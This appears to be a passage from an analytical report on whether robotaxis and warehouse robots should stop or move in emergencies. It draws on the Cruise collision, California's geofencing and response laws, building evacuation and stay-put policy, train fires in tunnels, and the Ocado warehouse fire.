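In six of the eleven reports, vehicles stopped in the way, and in four, vehicles moved when they should have stayed. These counts do not show which choice is more dangerous, because the table does not include how often vehicles made each one. If a fleet stopped in its lane 10,000 times and caused six serious incidents, but pulled over 100 times and caused four, pulling over would be more than 60 times as likely to cause an incident. Nobody knows how often the cars handled an emergency well, because a robotaxi that makes way for an ambulance without trouble does not get into the news.

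The rows also cover different numbers of events. The complaint from San Francisco's transport agency about repeated stops puts many events in one row, while the row for the car without headlights covers only that car. Five of the eleven rows come from a single hearing. Cities have reasons to collect such incidents and companies have reasons not to publicise them, so a rise in reports could mean more failures, more cars or more attention.

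California is starting to collect better figures. Regulations announced in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require companies to report the miles they drive and each time a vehicle becomes immobilised, which will give a rate per mile. But the definition of an immobilisation depends partly on whether a person had to intervene, so it may miss a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives off. A rate per emergency would be more useful, but somebody would also have to record the emergencies that went well.

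### The Cruise car that moved

The pedestrian collision in the table is the main evidence against a general rule of moving out of the way. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but also hit her, then stopped.

The car's software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, according to the recall report that Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator that November. The car was supposed to pull over out of traffic after such a collision, so it set off again with the woman underneath it. It travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 miles per hour before its final stop, according to the California DMV's order suspending Cruise's permits. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay in place after a similar collision.

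Cruise's report supports reading the case as an argument for staying stopped, since the dragging began when the car left a position where it should have stayed. Tandon and colleagues mention the dragging in their table, but in their discussion they describe a car that judged its surroundings unsafe and caused more harm by stopping suddenly, which makes the case look like another argument against stopping.

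Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the side of the car, but this car could not tell a scrape from a person under its wheels, and it moved anyway. In terms of the earlier comparison of the two risks, an accident would do enormous harm and was much more likely than usual because the car had just hit somebody, while moving would only clear the traffic lane.

Cruise estimated that, before the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The decision to pull over arises only after a collision, so the more relevant number is the chance of dragging someone each time a car pulls over after hitting something. That chance could be high even if the rate per mile is tiny.

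The lessons of the blackout and the Cruise collision are compatible because the cars were in different situations. A car waiting at a dark signal has hit nobody and can usually see whether the kerb is clear. After hitting something it cannot identify, a car should stay still until a person or a reliable sensor has confirmed that nobody is underneath or caught on it. The difficult cases lie between these two, such as a car that has stopped in front of an ambulance and lost a camera.

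### California's two-minute rule

In 2024 California passed a law, Assembly Bill 1777, that lets officials order driverless cars out of an area. It did not take effect until 1 July 2026, so the city could not use it during the blackout. Such an order is termed an "emergency geofencing message" in section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw. The message identifies a place, for example by address, junction or coordinates, and directs driverless vehicles to leave or avoid it because of an emergency.

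Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified". People often summarise the law as giving the cars two minutes to leave, but the limit applies to sending the instruction. A company that sends it after 90 seconds has met this duty even if a car is still in the area 15 minutes later.

The time until the last car has gone is the sum of several delays:

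$$T = t_{\mathrm{order}} + t_{\mathrm{company}} + t_{\mathrm{link}} + t_{\mathrm{drive}}.$$

Here $t_{\mathrm{order}}$ is the time an official needs to decide on the area and send the message, $t_{\mathrm{company}}$ is the time the company takes to issue its direction, $t_{\mathrm{link}}$ is the time the direction takes to reach the car, and $t_{\mathrm{drive}}$ is the time the car takes to get out. The law limits only $t_{\mathrm{company}}$. Suppose a car is at the centre of a circular area with a radius of 500 metres and has a straight road out. At 5 metres per second, a reasonable average in a city, the car needs 100 seconds. In a traffic jam at 1 metre per second, it needs more than eight minutes, and the whole process takes more than ten minutes even if everybody complies.

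The California DMV's wording has probably added to the confusion. Its announcement of the 2026 regulations states that companies must order their cars "to leave the identified areas within two minutes of receiving such messages". The two minutes could be the deadline for giving the order or for leaving the area. The announcement also states that any car already inside the area "must exit", and that a company whose cars violate the restriction may face limits on its permit or a suspension. The regulation itself, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, is closer to the statute. It defines an "avoidance area" as a place that a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid.

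It makes sense for the rule to cover when a company sends an instruction, because the company controls that but not the traffic, and it would be harsh to punish it because a fire engine had boxed in one of its cars. But firefighters need a clear road, and a prompt instruction is only a means to that. In the terms used for the warehouse, California has set a deadline for passing on the trigger but none for reaching a safe position. A second rule could at least require each company to report how many of its cars had left within five minutes.

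Leaving can also be the wrong response, because the shortest way out of the area may run past the fire, over a hose or through a crowd. The law leaves the choice between stopping and moving to an official at the scene. Each company must have a telephone line for emergency officials, and a remote operator must answer within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. An official near the car must be able to reach an operator just as quickly through a voice device in the vehicle.

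During the blackout, responders trying to reach driverless car companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. That figure is from *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, which Senator Dave Cortese's office published while promoting a further law. A similar backlog could keep companies from meeting the 30-second rule, because an outage that sends a thousand cars' requests to the remote staff will also bring a rush of calls from police officers and firefighters.

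### Who may give the order, and whether it arrives

California law allows a broad range of people to send a geofencing message, including but not limited to emergency dispatchers, police officers and first responders. An official who wants to start using the system has to notify the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. A town that waits until a wildfire is approaching to notify the company may not get that information in time.

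Each message must include an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and the official may extend that duration. This prevents a district from staying closed to driverless cars because somebody forgot to reopen it.

The statute does not specify how a company should check that a message is genuine. It allows any commonly available method of communication, so a fire chief can send a message with only a phone, but an impostor might be able to as well. A forged message could clear the robotaxis out of a whole district or send them all into the next one. Companies could gain some protection by agreeing on passwords or contact numbers with each agency during the set-up period. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires them to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against false vehicle control commands. However,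 the company has only two minutes, which limits how carefully it can check a message.

A geofencing message goes to the company, which passes it on to the cars, so it is useless if the cars are out of contact. This is especially likely in an emergency, because a fire or an earthquake can take down mobile phone masts and thousands of people using their phones can overload the rest. The voice device in the car and the remote operator's controls also need a working link.

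California's DMV regulations require a company to monitor the link to each driverless car over a redundant network. The company must also describe what the car can do if the link fails or deteriorates, and who does what once the car has reached a minimal risk condition. A company could design its cars either to pull over or to stop in their lane when they lose contact, as long as it described the approach and the DMV accepted it. For other failures of the driving system, the company must describe how the car can come to a controlled stop, including how it moves a safe distance from active traffic lanes "to the extent practicable".

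The most dependable remedy is a person who can get into the car and drive it. If a car has an override system that allows this, the statute requires the company to give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. Taking over can still be slow. In August 2025, a driverless car became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and nobody could redirect it. According to Senator Dave Cortese's office, a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get in and move it. Some newer robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, so if one loses its remote connection, responders may have to push or tow it.

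### What the companies objected to

The DMV published its draft regulations in April 2025 and revised them twice before adopting them a year later. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that commenters objected to the draft definition of the avoidance area because it created requirements beyond those in Assembly Bill 1777. The DMV agreed and rewrote the definition to follow the statute. The duty to issue a direction remained after this dispute over how far the rule should go, so it would be hard to argue now that the regulation requires cars to be gone in two minutes.

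The draft would have required remote staff to be able to let an official move the car. Manufacturers of purpose-built robotaxis also objected that they might not be able to comply, because their vehicles have no manual controls. The final wording brings the requirement back into line with the statute and applies it only to vehicles fitted with an override system. This is fair to the manufacturers, but it makes the rule weakest for the cars that are hardest to move.

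The DMV also dropped a plan to issue individual permits to remote assistants, who advise a car without driving it. Commenters had argued that assistants are not responsible for the driving, and the DMV added that permits would be a burden because turnover is high. The blackout seems to weaken the commenters' argument slightly, since a car waiting for advice can block a road even if the assistant isn't driving it. Senator Markey's office (2026) found that companies' standards and qualifications for remote assistants vary widely, and urged the federal government to investigate.

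The requirement for a voice device in each car may also face a legal challenge. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal commentary, the requirement could conflict with the federal government's authority over vehicle design. The geofencing rule seems less open to this objection because it governs how a company operates its fleet.

### Penalties and federal pressure

California has since passed Senate Bill 1246, which penalises companies when their driverless cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The bill became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $10,000. To collect a penalty, a city attorney or county counsel has to sue the company, and the city or county keeps the money.

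Thirty minutes is a long time to block a fire engine, and a car that held up a crew for 20 minutes would still be within the limit. If a single car caused the 40-minute ambulance delay in the blackout, it would have exceeded the limit. The threshold makes more sense as a test of how quickly a company can send somebody to remove a car, which much of the law covers. Conklin (2026), arguing for the bill on behalf of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, pointed out that companies had no duty to provide help at the scene.

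According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the new law requires a company to dispatch a local technician immediately after a crash or a request from an emergency official. If its whole fleet fails, the company must immediately tell the affected cities where its cars are and what condition they are in. It must also have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This addresses the backlog directly, but a connection helps little if no one is free to answer it. The law also adds traffic and parking enforcement staff to the list of emergency officials.

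An earlier, stricter version of the bill required a fixed ratio of remote staff to vehicles and required technicians to arrive within ten minutes, regardless of distance or traffic. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to both requirements. It argued that remote drivers and remote assistants do very different jobs, and that the ratio did not reflect how often cars request help. The objection to the ratio has some merit, since the number of staff a fleet needs depends on how many requests arrive together, and a ratio based on ordinary days could be far too low in a blackout. The enacted law leaves the DMV to set reasonable response times by July 2028.

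The federal government has so far relied on pressure. On 8 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejects the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and calls the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that is inadequate even though no part has broken. In *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), Axios interpreted the letter as aimed at Waymo, which then had driverless cars in 11 US cities.

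In the letter, the agency asked developers to present their solutions at meetings by the end of the month and warned that it would use its enforcement powers. It did not specify how quickly a car must clear a scene, or when it should stop or move. That leaves room for better designs, but a company could also address the complaint about blocked ambulances by making its cars pull away sooner. This could injure people, as in the Cruise collision, when the car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

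Texas relies more on what companies certify in advance. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025 and enforced from 2026, requires companies to get authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially. A company must certify that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails, and give first responders a plan that explains how to contact the company and remove a vehicle from the road. The certification would do little about the incident near the shooting in Austin, because a car that has stopped in front of an ambulance may already be in a minimal risk condition. The plan is more likely to help, but only if the people at the scene have read it.

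California's DMV can now also restrict where a company's cars may drive, how fast, in what weather and in what numbers. In November 2026, it used its powers to ban Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The regulations reserve that term for conditions likely to cause or worsen a severe injury before an investigation can finish. Such a ban keeps the cars away from places where stopping is especially dangerous, but they still need somewhere safe to stop on the roads still open to them.

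## Fire alarms and evacuation: what the comparison teaches and where it fails

Building managers have planned for emergencies much longer than robotaxi companies have. Their most familiar plan, in which everybody leaves when the fire alarm sounds, is an obvious model for a machine that has to reach a safe position before a deadline. Fire safety also includes plans for staying in place, and people have died because they followed such a plan after staying was no longer safe.

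### How an evacuation works

A fire notice at the University of Cambridge gives a typical procedure. When people hear the continuous alarm, they leave by the nearest exit without waiting to be told. They don't use the lifts or go back for their belongings. They walk to the assembly point by a safe outdoor route, where they report anything they know about the fire and keep the roadway clear for fire engines. They stay out of every building until someone in charge lets them return.

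Most of these rules save people from making a decision. The alarm has only one meaning, so nobody has to interpret it, and nobody has to judge whether there is time to save a laptop. The assembly point also lets people find out who is missing. At the University of Greenwich, fire wardens sweep their zones on the way out and tell security about anyone who may still be inside. Without that report, firefighters might search an empty building or fail to search an occupied one.

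Wardens also direct people to the nearest exit, which is often not the way they came in. The Scottish Government's consultation draft *Practical fire safety guidance for existing non-residential premises* says that members of the public, left to themselves, generally use the routes they know, and that it is therefore an advantage if escape routes follow the ordinary ways through a building.

### The timing rule

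Fire engineers compare the time people need to get out with the time before conditions become deadly. An escape plan works only if

$$t_{\mathrm{detect}} + t_{\mathrm{start}} + t_{\mathrm{move}} < t_{\mathrm{available}}.$$

Here $t_{\mathrm{detect}}$ is the time from the start of the fire to the alarm, $t_{\mathrm{start}}$ is the time people take to react and set off, and $t_{\mathrm{move}}$ is the time from then until the last person is out. Engineers call the left-hand side the required safe egress time and the right-hand side the available safe egress time.

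Suppose 100 people are in a room with two exits, each 800 mm wide, and a fire blocks one of them. The alarm sounds after 30 seconds, and people set off a minute later. The first person reaches the remaining door in 10 seconds, and one person per second can pass through it. The room is empty after $30 + 60 + 10 + 100 = 200$ seconds. If smoke makes the room deadly after 300 seconds, everyone escapes with 100 seconds to spare. If people first spend another two minutes finishing emails and packing bags, emptying the room takes 320 seconds, and the last 20 people are still inside when the smoke becomes deadly.

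Walking faster would hardly help, because people spend most of the movement time queuing at the door, and it can even slow the evacuation. *Emergency Management Systems and Algorithms* (Bi and Gelenbe, 2019), a survey of evacuation research, describes simulations of a crowd leaving a room by one exit. The crowd got out sooner when people wanted to move faster, but only up to a point, after which it took longer. Researchers rely on such models partly because they have little data from real evacuations.

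Building guidance often expresses the timing rule as a distance, which is easier to check. Where people can escape in more than one direction, the Scottish Government suggests a maximum of 45 metres to a place of reasonable safety in buildings closed to the public, and 18 metres in places mainly for people who need more time to evacuate. Walking 45 metres at a normal speed of 1.2 m/s takes 38 seconds, and moving 18 metres at 0.5 m/s takes 36 seconds. At these speeds, the two limits allow about the same time.

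### When people should stay

In many blocks of flats, the plan is for residents to stay put unless the fire or smoke reaches their own flat. Walls, floors and fire doors should contain the fire where it started, and the stairs stay clear for firefighters. Leaving a protected flat can be more dangerous than staying if the staircase is smoky.

The "stay put" plan depends on the building containing the fire, which Grenfell Tower in London did not do. On 14 June 2017, a fire that began in a fourth-floor kitchen spread out of the flat and up the combustible cladding on the outside. It reached the 23rd floor within 30 minutes and killed 72 people, according to Good Morning America's *Inquiry finds that 'stay put' strategy failed in deadly London tower blaze*.

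Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who gave expert evidence to the Grenfell Tower inquiry, concluded that the "stay put" advice had "effectively failed" by 1.26 a.m., 32 minutes after the first emergency call. Inside Housing's *'Stay put' failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave* reports her finding that smoke filled the staircase from 1.40 a.m. Apps's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54* explains that the inquiry decided the fire brigade should have withdrawn the advice between 1.30 and 1.50 a.m. The brigade did not tell residents to leave until 2.47 a.m.

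According to Lane, only 14 minutes passed between the failure of "stay put" and the smoke in the staircase, so anyone who waited for proof that staying had failed would have had little time to leave. The same problem can arise when a robot halts. If the robot is supposed to stay in place until conditions get worse, its designers should choose signs of trouble that will make it move and that appear while the way out is still open.

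The fire brigade was slow to see this partly because it trusted the building. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Inquiry report*, the inquiry found that the brigade was reluctant to believe a building could ever break the building regulations. It also found that an order to evacuate by 1.50 a.m. would probably have saved many more lives.

The stay put policy had seemed well founded. Inside Housing's *Where did the stay put policy come from* recounts that official guidance had dismissed a more cautious approach as "unduly pessimistic" because neither experience nor statistics from fires in flats justified it. Such statistics describe ordinary buildings and are a poor guide to one with combustible cladding. Later guidance, from 2014, warned fire services that unexpected fire spread could make staying untenable and said that owners should have an evacuation plan "if necessary", but most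 owners of high-rise blocks never made one. The inquiry's chairman recommended making such plans a legal duty, according to Building Construction Design.

People who cannot use stairs may have to stay inside for a while, even during a full evacuation. Wardens at Greenwich direct or help them to a refuge. In the Scottish guidance, this is a space inside a protected staircase, large enough for a wheelchair, where they can wait until it is safe to use the stairs. A refuge is part of the evacuation because someone is supposed to come for the person in it, so it must stay survivable for longer than the rescue takes. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014* (2014) legally requires safe areas in railway tunnels over a kilometre long to remain survivable until everyone has left for a "final place of safety".

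### Doors and lifts that respond to the alarm

Some machines in buildings already have a fallback for fires. Under the Scottish guidance, an electrically powered lock on an escape route should release when the alarm sounds, when the power fails, or when someone uses the manual release beside the door. A powered sliding door across an escape route should open in the same cases.

An automatic fire door, by contrast, should close by itself when the alarm sounds. Moving smoke can trigger its motion sensor and open it when it should be holding the smoke back, so the alarm should disable the automatic opening while still letting people open the door by hand. The same alarm opens one door and closes the other because the designers decided beforehand what each door is for.

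Lifts provide a closer comparison because they move. In many buildings, a smoke detector or a firefighter's key switch recalls them. The passengers' buttons in a recalled lift stop working, and the lift travels nonstop to a designated floor, usually the one with the main entrance, where it opens its doors and stays. If a detector on that floor triggered the recall, the lift goes to an alternate floor instead. Firefighters can then take control of it with a key.

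Recall stops a lift from halting between floors, where it would trap its passengers, and from answering calls that could open its doors on the burning floor. The lift runs in its own shaft, needs no map, and has nobody in its path, so the chance $q$ of causing an accident on the way is tiny. A warehouse robot crossing an aisle full of people has a much harder journey.

### Trains on fire in tunnels

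Railways offer some evidence about this choice, because some burning trains have stopped in tunnels and others have kept going. On 28 October 1995, an electrical fault set fire to a crowded metro train in Baku, Azerbaijan, shortly after it left Ulduz station. The train stopped in the tunnel about 200 yards from a station, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). The lights went out, and passengers broke the windows to escape. Officials counted at least 289 dead, including 28 children, while other counts at the time were as high as 337. Most died from carbon monoxide given off by burning materials in the carriages, according to Deseret News' *300 die in Azerbaijan subway fire* (1995).

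Valentin Ageyev, of the Moscow metro's fire department, told reporters that the driver should probably have continued slowly to the next station. The Moscow Times' *Azerbaijan Mourns 300 Dead After Metro Fire* also mentions an expert who said trying to reach a station was the normal procedure. The next station was about 2 km ahead, or four minutes at 30 km/h.

These experts spoke from another country within days of the fire. The electrical fault may have stopped the train, in which case the driver had no choice to make. The Baku fire shows how deadly stopping in a tunnel can be, but it is weaker evidence that the driver made a mistake.

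Two fires in Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, which is nearly 14 km long, make a better comparison. *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire* (Hisamune and Nakayama, 2015) reconstructs both from newspapers and other records. In December 1969, the crew of a sleeper train carrying about 500 people found a fire in the generator car. The operating manual required an immediate stop. The driver thought stopping in the tunnel would hamper evacuation and firefighting, so he kept going while other crew members moved passengers away from the fire. About five minutes later, he stopped the train 300 metres beyond the exit. Nobody was hurt, but the railway disciplined him for breaking the rule.

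In November 1972, another night train was carrying about 760 people through the same tunnel when its dining car caught fire. This time the driver followed the manual and stopped 5.3 km from the entrance. The crew tried to put out the fire and then to uncouple the burning car. When they decided to drive the front of the train out, the power failed, 39 minutes after the train had stopped. Thirty people died, all from carbon monoxide poisoning, and 714 were injured. Hisamune and Nakayama estimate that the train could have left the tunnel in 5 to 10 minutes if it had kept going. They also think the 1972 crew obeyed the manual because the railway had punished the 1969 driver.

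The railway then changed the manual to say that a train that can still run should leave the tunnel before stopping, and it withdrew the driver's punishment. The two fires started in different kinds of car and in different parts of the train, so they were not a controlled experiment. But Japanese National Railways ran many fire tests on stationary and moving trains, and *Research on Prevention of Train Fire* (Takita, 1977) concluded from this work that a train on fire in a tunnel should proceed.

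European law now has a similar rule. After an incident in a tunnel, the driver should take the train out or to the next "evacuation and rescue point", a marked stopping place with water for firefighters and a way for passengers to reach a safe area. But if a defect that could affect the train's running appears before the train reaches the tunnel, the driver should stop outside, so the right response to the same defect depends on where the train is.

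The European Commission also limits the distance between these points, and from them to the tunnel entrances, to 5 km on lines for category A passenger trains and 20 km on lines for category B trains, in which passengers can shelter from the fire in another part of the train. At 80 km/h, a train covers these distances in 3 minutes 45 seconds and 15 minutes. Bane NOR, which manages Norway's railways, expects trains to be able to drive out of a 20 km tunnel with a fire on board. The trains' fire barriers must withstand a fully developed fire for at least 15 minutes, and the trains must be able to keep running for that long. A train that could run for only 15 minutes would have no margin at 80 km/h and would stop 5 km short at 60 km/h.

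A train on fire may also be unable to complete the journey. In 1996, a shuttle carrying lorries was on fire when it entered the Channel Tunnel, and its operator, Eurotunnel, planned to drive it to England. A warning of a possible derailment forced the driver to stop 19 km into the tunnel, and the overhead power failed seconds later. All 34 people on board survived because they could escape into a separate service tunnel. Eurotunnel then adopted a policy of making a controlled stop and evacuating people into the service tunnel, which they can reach through connecting passages every 375 metres. With safety that close, stopping early makes more sense than driving for many more minutes with a growing fire.

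A rule to keep moving needs a second plan for when a train gets stuck. In 2011, an express train caught fire in a tunnel in Hokkaido, Japan, stopped there and burned out. The passengers survived because they left on their own initiative. The local railway's manual required staff to see a fire before confirming it, which delayed the evacuation, according to Mass Transit's *Sapporo*. All the Japanese companies in the article told drivers not to stop in tunnels, but none gave clear instructions for a train that had already stopped in one.

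### Testing the comparison

Nakao, in *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel*, notes that the old rule required an emergency stop however long the tunnel was, and warns against simply applying existing safety measures to new systems. The same caution applies to using evacuation rules for robots, because robots differ from people in several important ways.

An evacuation is meant to save the people who leave, so it has to include everyone. A robot with nobody on board can be left to burn if it is not in the way and will not make the fire worse. A warehouse could move only the robots on escape routes and leave the rest in place, so that fewer machines are moving among the people leaving. A driverless car with passengers is more like a train. European law recognises that when a train stops in a tunnel for more than ten minutes, its passengers may panic and climb out into danger, even if the train itself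 is not in danger. Passengers in a car stopped on a motorway might do the same.

Robots also start moving sooner. The 100 people in the example took a minute to set off, nearly a third of their total time, and robots would need hardly any of that minute. But robots would follow a bad rule just as quickly. The driver in 1969 could see that the manual was wrong for a long tunnel, and his disobedience probably saved lives. Automated trains following that manual would have stopped in the tunnel every time. Designers have to work out the exceptions in advance or give someone the authority to overrule the machine.

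Another difference is that robots with the same software can all fail in the same way. People in a crowd can also make the same mistake, but some will usually notice a blocked exit and try another. If each of the twelve warehouse robots has a 1% chance of getting stranded when the alarm sounds, and the failures are independent, at least one robot gets stranded in about 11% of alarms, and there is almost no chance of losing all twelve. If a single software fault strands them all in 1% of alarms, the average is still 0.12 robots per alarm, but all twelve fail together. Twelve stopped robots could block the aisle, which people may still be able to use when only one has stopped.

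People leaving a building normally leave the fire behind, but a robot might carry it along, because its battery can burn. Sending a robot with an overheating battery to wait beside eleven others could turn a small fire into a large one. The European rule for trains is more useful here than the rule for people in buildings, since it keeps a defective train out of the tunnel. A burning robot may need to stop away from both the escape route and the other robots, and stopping in place may be the best it can do.

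The biggest difference is that people leave a building for their own safety, whereas a robot with no one aboard moves mainly for the safety of others. Its deadline therefore depends on when people will need the space it occupies. If people set off a minute after the alarm, a robot in the escape aisle has about a minute to clear it, even if the smoke will take five minutes to arrive. So doors and lifts are better models for a warehouse robot than an office worker is.

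### Lessons that still apply

Several parts of the evacuation procedure work for machines with small changes. The alarm should mean one thing for each robot, though it can mean different things for different robots, as it does for doors. Conflicting orders are dangerous. In the 1972 fire, passengers at the front of the train received orders both to leave and to wait inside, and all the passengers who died were from that part.

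Abandoning the current task is also sensible, unless doing so would create a new danger. A robot holding a heavy bin two metres up should lower it first. The TORU robots' fire alarm mode lets each robot finish its handling task before it stops, which may take too long if the task is slow. A better rule would be to do only as much of the task as is needed to make the load safe.

A head count is easier with robots than with people, because each robot can report its own position. However, a robot that has lost its connection is also the one most likely to be stranded. The control system should therefore give the wardens or the fire service a list of the robots that have not confirmed their arrival, with their last known positions.

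Robots should also stay out until a person releases them. An alarm can stop before the building is safe, for example because the fire has burned through its wiring. If the robots went back to work as soon as the alarm stopped or the network returned, they could drive into firefighters or across their hoses.

Drills are probably the most valuable practice to copy. European law requires a full-scale exercise, including evacuation and rescue, before a railway tunnel longer than a kilometre opens, and the emergency plan must set the frequency of further exercises. Hisamune and Nakayama explain that railway staff need reminding because, over the years, people who remember an accident move to other jobs and people who have never heard of it replace them. This kind of forgetting does not affect robots, but a software update or a new shelf can make an old drill irrelevant, so a warehouse should repeat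 the drill after such changes.

Robot drills also have an advantage over human ones, because when a drill exposes a software fault in one robot, engineers can correct it in the whole fleet. To find such faults, the drill should include a lost network connection, a blocked route and a robot that does not respond. Some drills should also include staff walking out by their usual routes.

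## What makes a position safe

The hypothetical warehouse has a holding area for its twelve robots, but marking it with painted lines does not make it safe. The problems with other places where the robots could stop help show what the area needs.

### Five places that fail

A safe position has to be away from the hazard and out of its likely path. A robot can quickly reach the nearest gap between two shelves and leave the aisle clear, but if a fire is spreading along those shelves, it will soon reach the robot.

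A safe position has to be out of people's way as well as free of anything that could burn. A bare patch of concrete beside the emergency exit is unsuitable because people leaving the building need that space, and there may be a fire extinguisher on the wall behind it. The position also has to be out of the way of firefighters, who arrive later and may use different doors.

The machine must also be able to reach the position with the abilities it still has. A storeroom behind a fire door meets the first two conditions, but a robot without arms cannot open the door once the alarm has closed it.

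A safe position has to be free when the machines need it and large enough to hold them all. The loading bay has a wide entrance and no fire door, and it is empty on most days, but on the day of the fire a lorry is unloading there and pallets cover the floor. Even when the bay is empty, if it holds only eight of the twelve robots, the other four will queue in the entrance.

A safe position has to be tolerable for as long as the emergency lasts, which can be far longer than people need to get out. In a building fire, for example, the yard outside always has room, and nothing there can burn. But in heavy rain, robots built for indoor use might survive there for ten minutes and not for a whole night.

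The length of the stay matters because risk accumulates. Let $r(p,t)$ be the risk per hour, to the machine and everyone else, when the machine stands at position $p$ at time $t$. If it arrives at time $t_a$ and the emergency ends at time $D$, the position is safe only if

$$\int_{t_a}^{D} r(p,t)\,dt \leq R,$$

where $R$ is the highest total risk that people will accept. Suppose a car on a hard shoulder has one chance in 10,000 per hour of being hit, and the limit is one in 5,000. The shoulder is then safe for two hours but not overnight.

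### The fire at Andover

On 5 February 2019, a robot caught fire in one of the online supermarket Ocado's warehouses, at Andover in southern England. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes two storage grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Robots drove over the top of the grids and picked groceries out of them. Ocado had not designed the grids for people to enter.

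An electrical arc started the fire at 1.41 a.m. while the robot was charging. The smoke detection system did not detect the fire as it was designed to, and an engineer noticed it at 2.15. Staff tried to deal with it themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2.26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. Nobody called the fire service until about an hour after the fire began. Crews from seven fire services fought it for four days, and the building was a total loss.

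That weekend, The Times quoted an unnamed firefighter who said that robots were still moving on the grid when crews went in and had hampered them. According to Reuters' *Ocado denies robots moving when firefighters tackled warehouse blaze*, the company said a safety system had immobilised the robots as soon as the fire alarm went off, and the fire service did not recognise the quote. IFSEC Global, a fire and security publication, adds that Ocado made a legal complaint about the Times article. The fire authority's July report does not mention moving robots, and neither does its September report, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), although the reviewers had security footage and firefighters' body-camera video. The story is weak evidence because it rests on one anonymous witness.

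If the robots froze when the alarm sounded, as Ocado says, hundreds of them were left standing on a structure that was packed with groceries and already partly on fire. The July report puts the number of robots at over 500, and the September report puts it at over 1,000.

The robots could probably have left the grid if they had had somewhere to go. Reuters gives their speed as four metres per second, so the longest trip along the tracks, 200 metres from one corner of a grid to the opposite corner, would take 50 seconds. Eleven minutes passed between the engineer noticing the fire and the sprinklers coming on, which would have left plenty of time for robots to queue to leave.

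Clearing the grid might not have saved the building. The September report concludes that a total loss was the only possible outcome given the late call and the other contributory factors. Neither report lists the robots' positions among those factors. Moving robots can also collide and start a fire. ITPro's *Ocado bot collision causes warehouse fire* describes a later fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse that damaged less than 1% of the grid.

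### Why insurers want robots off the grid

Insurers now advise owners of such warehouses to recall the robots. In *Top-loading automated storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)*, the Nordic insurer If recommends an area where all the robots can gather when the system detects a fire. If the area has to be on top of the grid, nothing should be stored below it. Full containers there could fuel a fire under the robots, and a burning robot could ignite the goods inside.

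In slides for the insurer FM Global, Plummer (2020) recommends clearing robots from the grid because they obstruct the fire protection and create a hazard. The sprinklers are on the ceiling, so a robot parked over an open container can keep water out of it. Plummer also recommends that early detection trigger the recall before the sprinklers operate. This would not have helped at Andover for the first half hour, because the detection system missed the fire.

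The hazard is mainly to firefighters. Sprinklers may not put out a fire deep inside a grid, so crews may have to take the structure apart to reach it. *Top–Loading ASRS Pre-incident Planning* (2024) contains a sample fire plan for an imaginary car parts warehouse, where 65 robots run on a grid 6 metres high. Each robot weighs about 136 kg, and crews can remove the metal columns beneath them without special tools. Under the plan, crews must check that no robot is overhead before they remove a column.

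In the sample plan, the robots' response depends on where the smoke is. If it is above the grid, all 65 robots go to a docking area with no storage below. If it is at the docking area, the chargers switch off and the robots stop where they are on the grid, which is sensible because a recall would send them into the fire. The plan resembles lift recall, except that a lift has an alternate floor to go to and these robots have no alternate destination.

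The robots also charge in the docking area, which is a weakness. The Andover fire started at a charger, and a similar fire in the imaginary warehouse would take away the only safe position when the robots needed it. Smoke could also reach the docking area after the recall had begun, and the plan does not specify which command should then take priority. A second holding area away from the chargers would solve much of this, though it would leave less space for storage.

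Fire and Rescue NSW's *Automatic storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)* (2024) recommends that designers in New South Wales consider the data sheet on these systems from the insurer FM Global. But neither If nor the sample plan gives test results showing how much a recall reduces the damage, so the case for recall rests on engineering judgement.

### Evacuation zones

Robots on an ordinary warehouse floor have more places to stand, so a site can mark the areas they must leave instead of assigning them a place to go. The Danish manufacturer Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) supports this in MiR Fleet, the software that coordinates its robots. Its guide *MiR Fleet PC Getting Started* (2021) has a section on using evacuation zones.

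Mobile Industrial Robots' listing *AI Automation Smart Fire Alarm Module* describes another company's add-on that connects a building's fire alarm to MiR Fleet. When the alarm sounds, the robots leave the zones the site has marked. After the evacuation, they can resume their tasks or recover interrupted missions.

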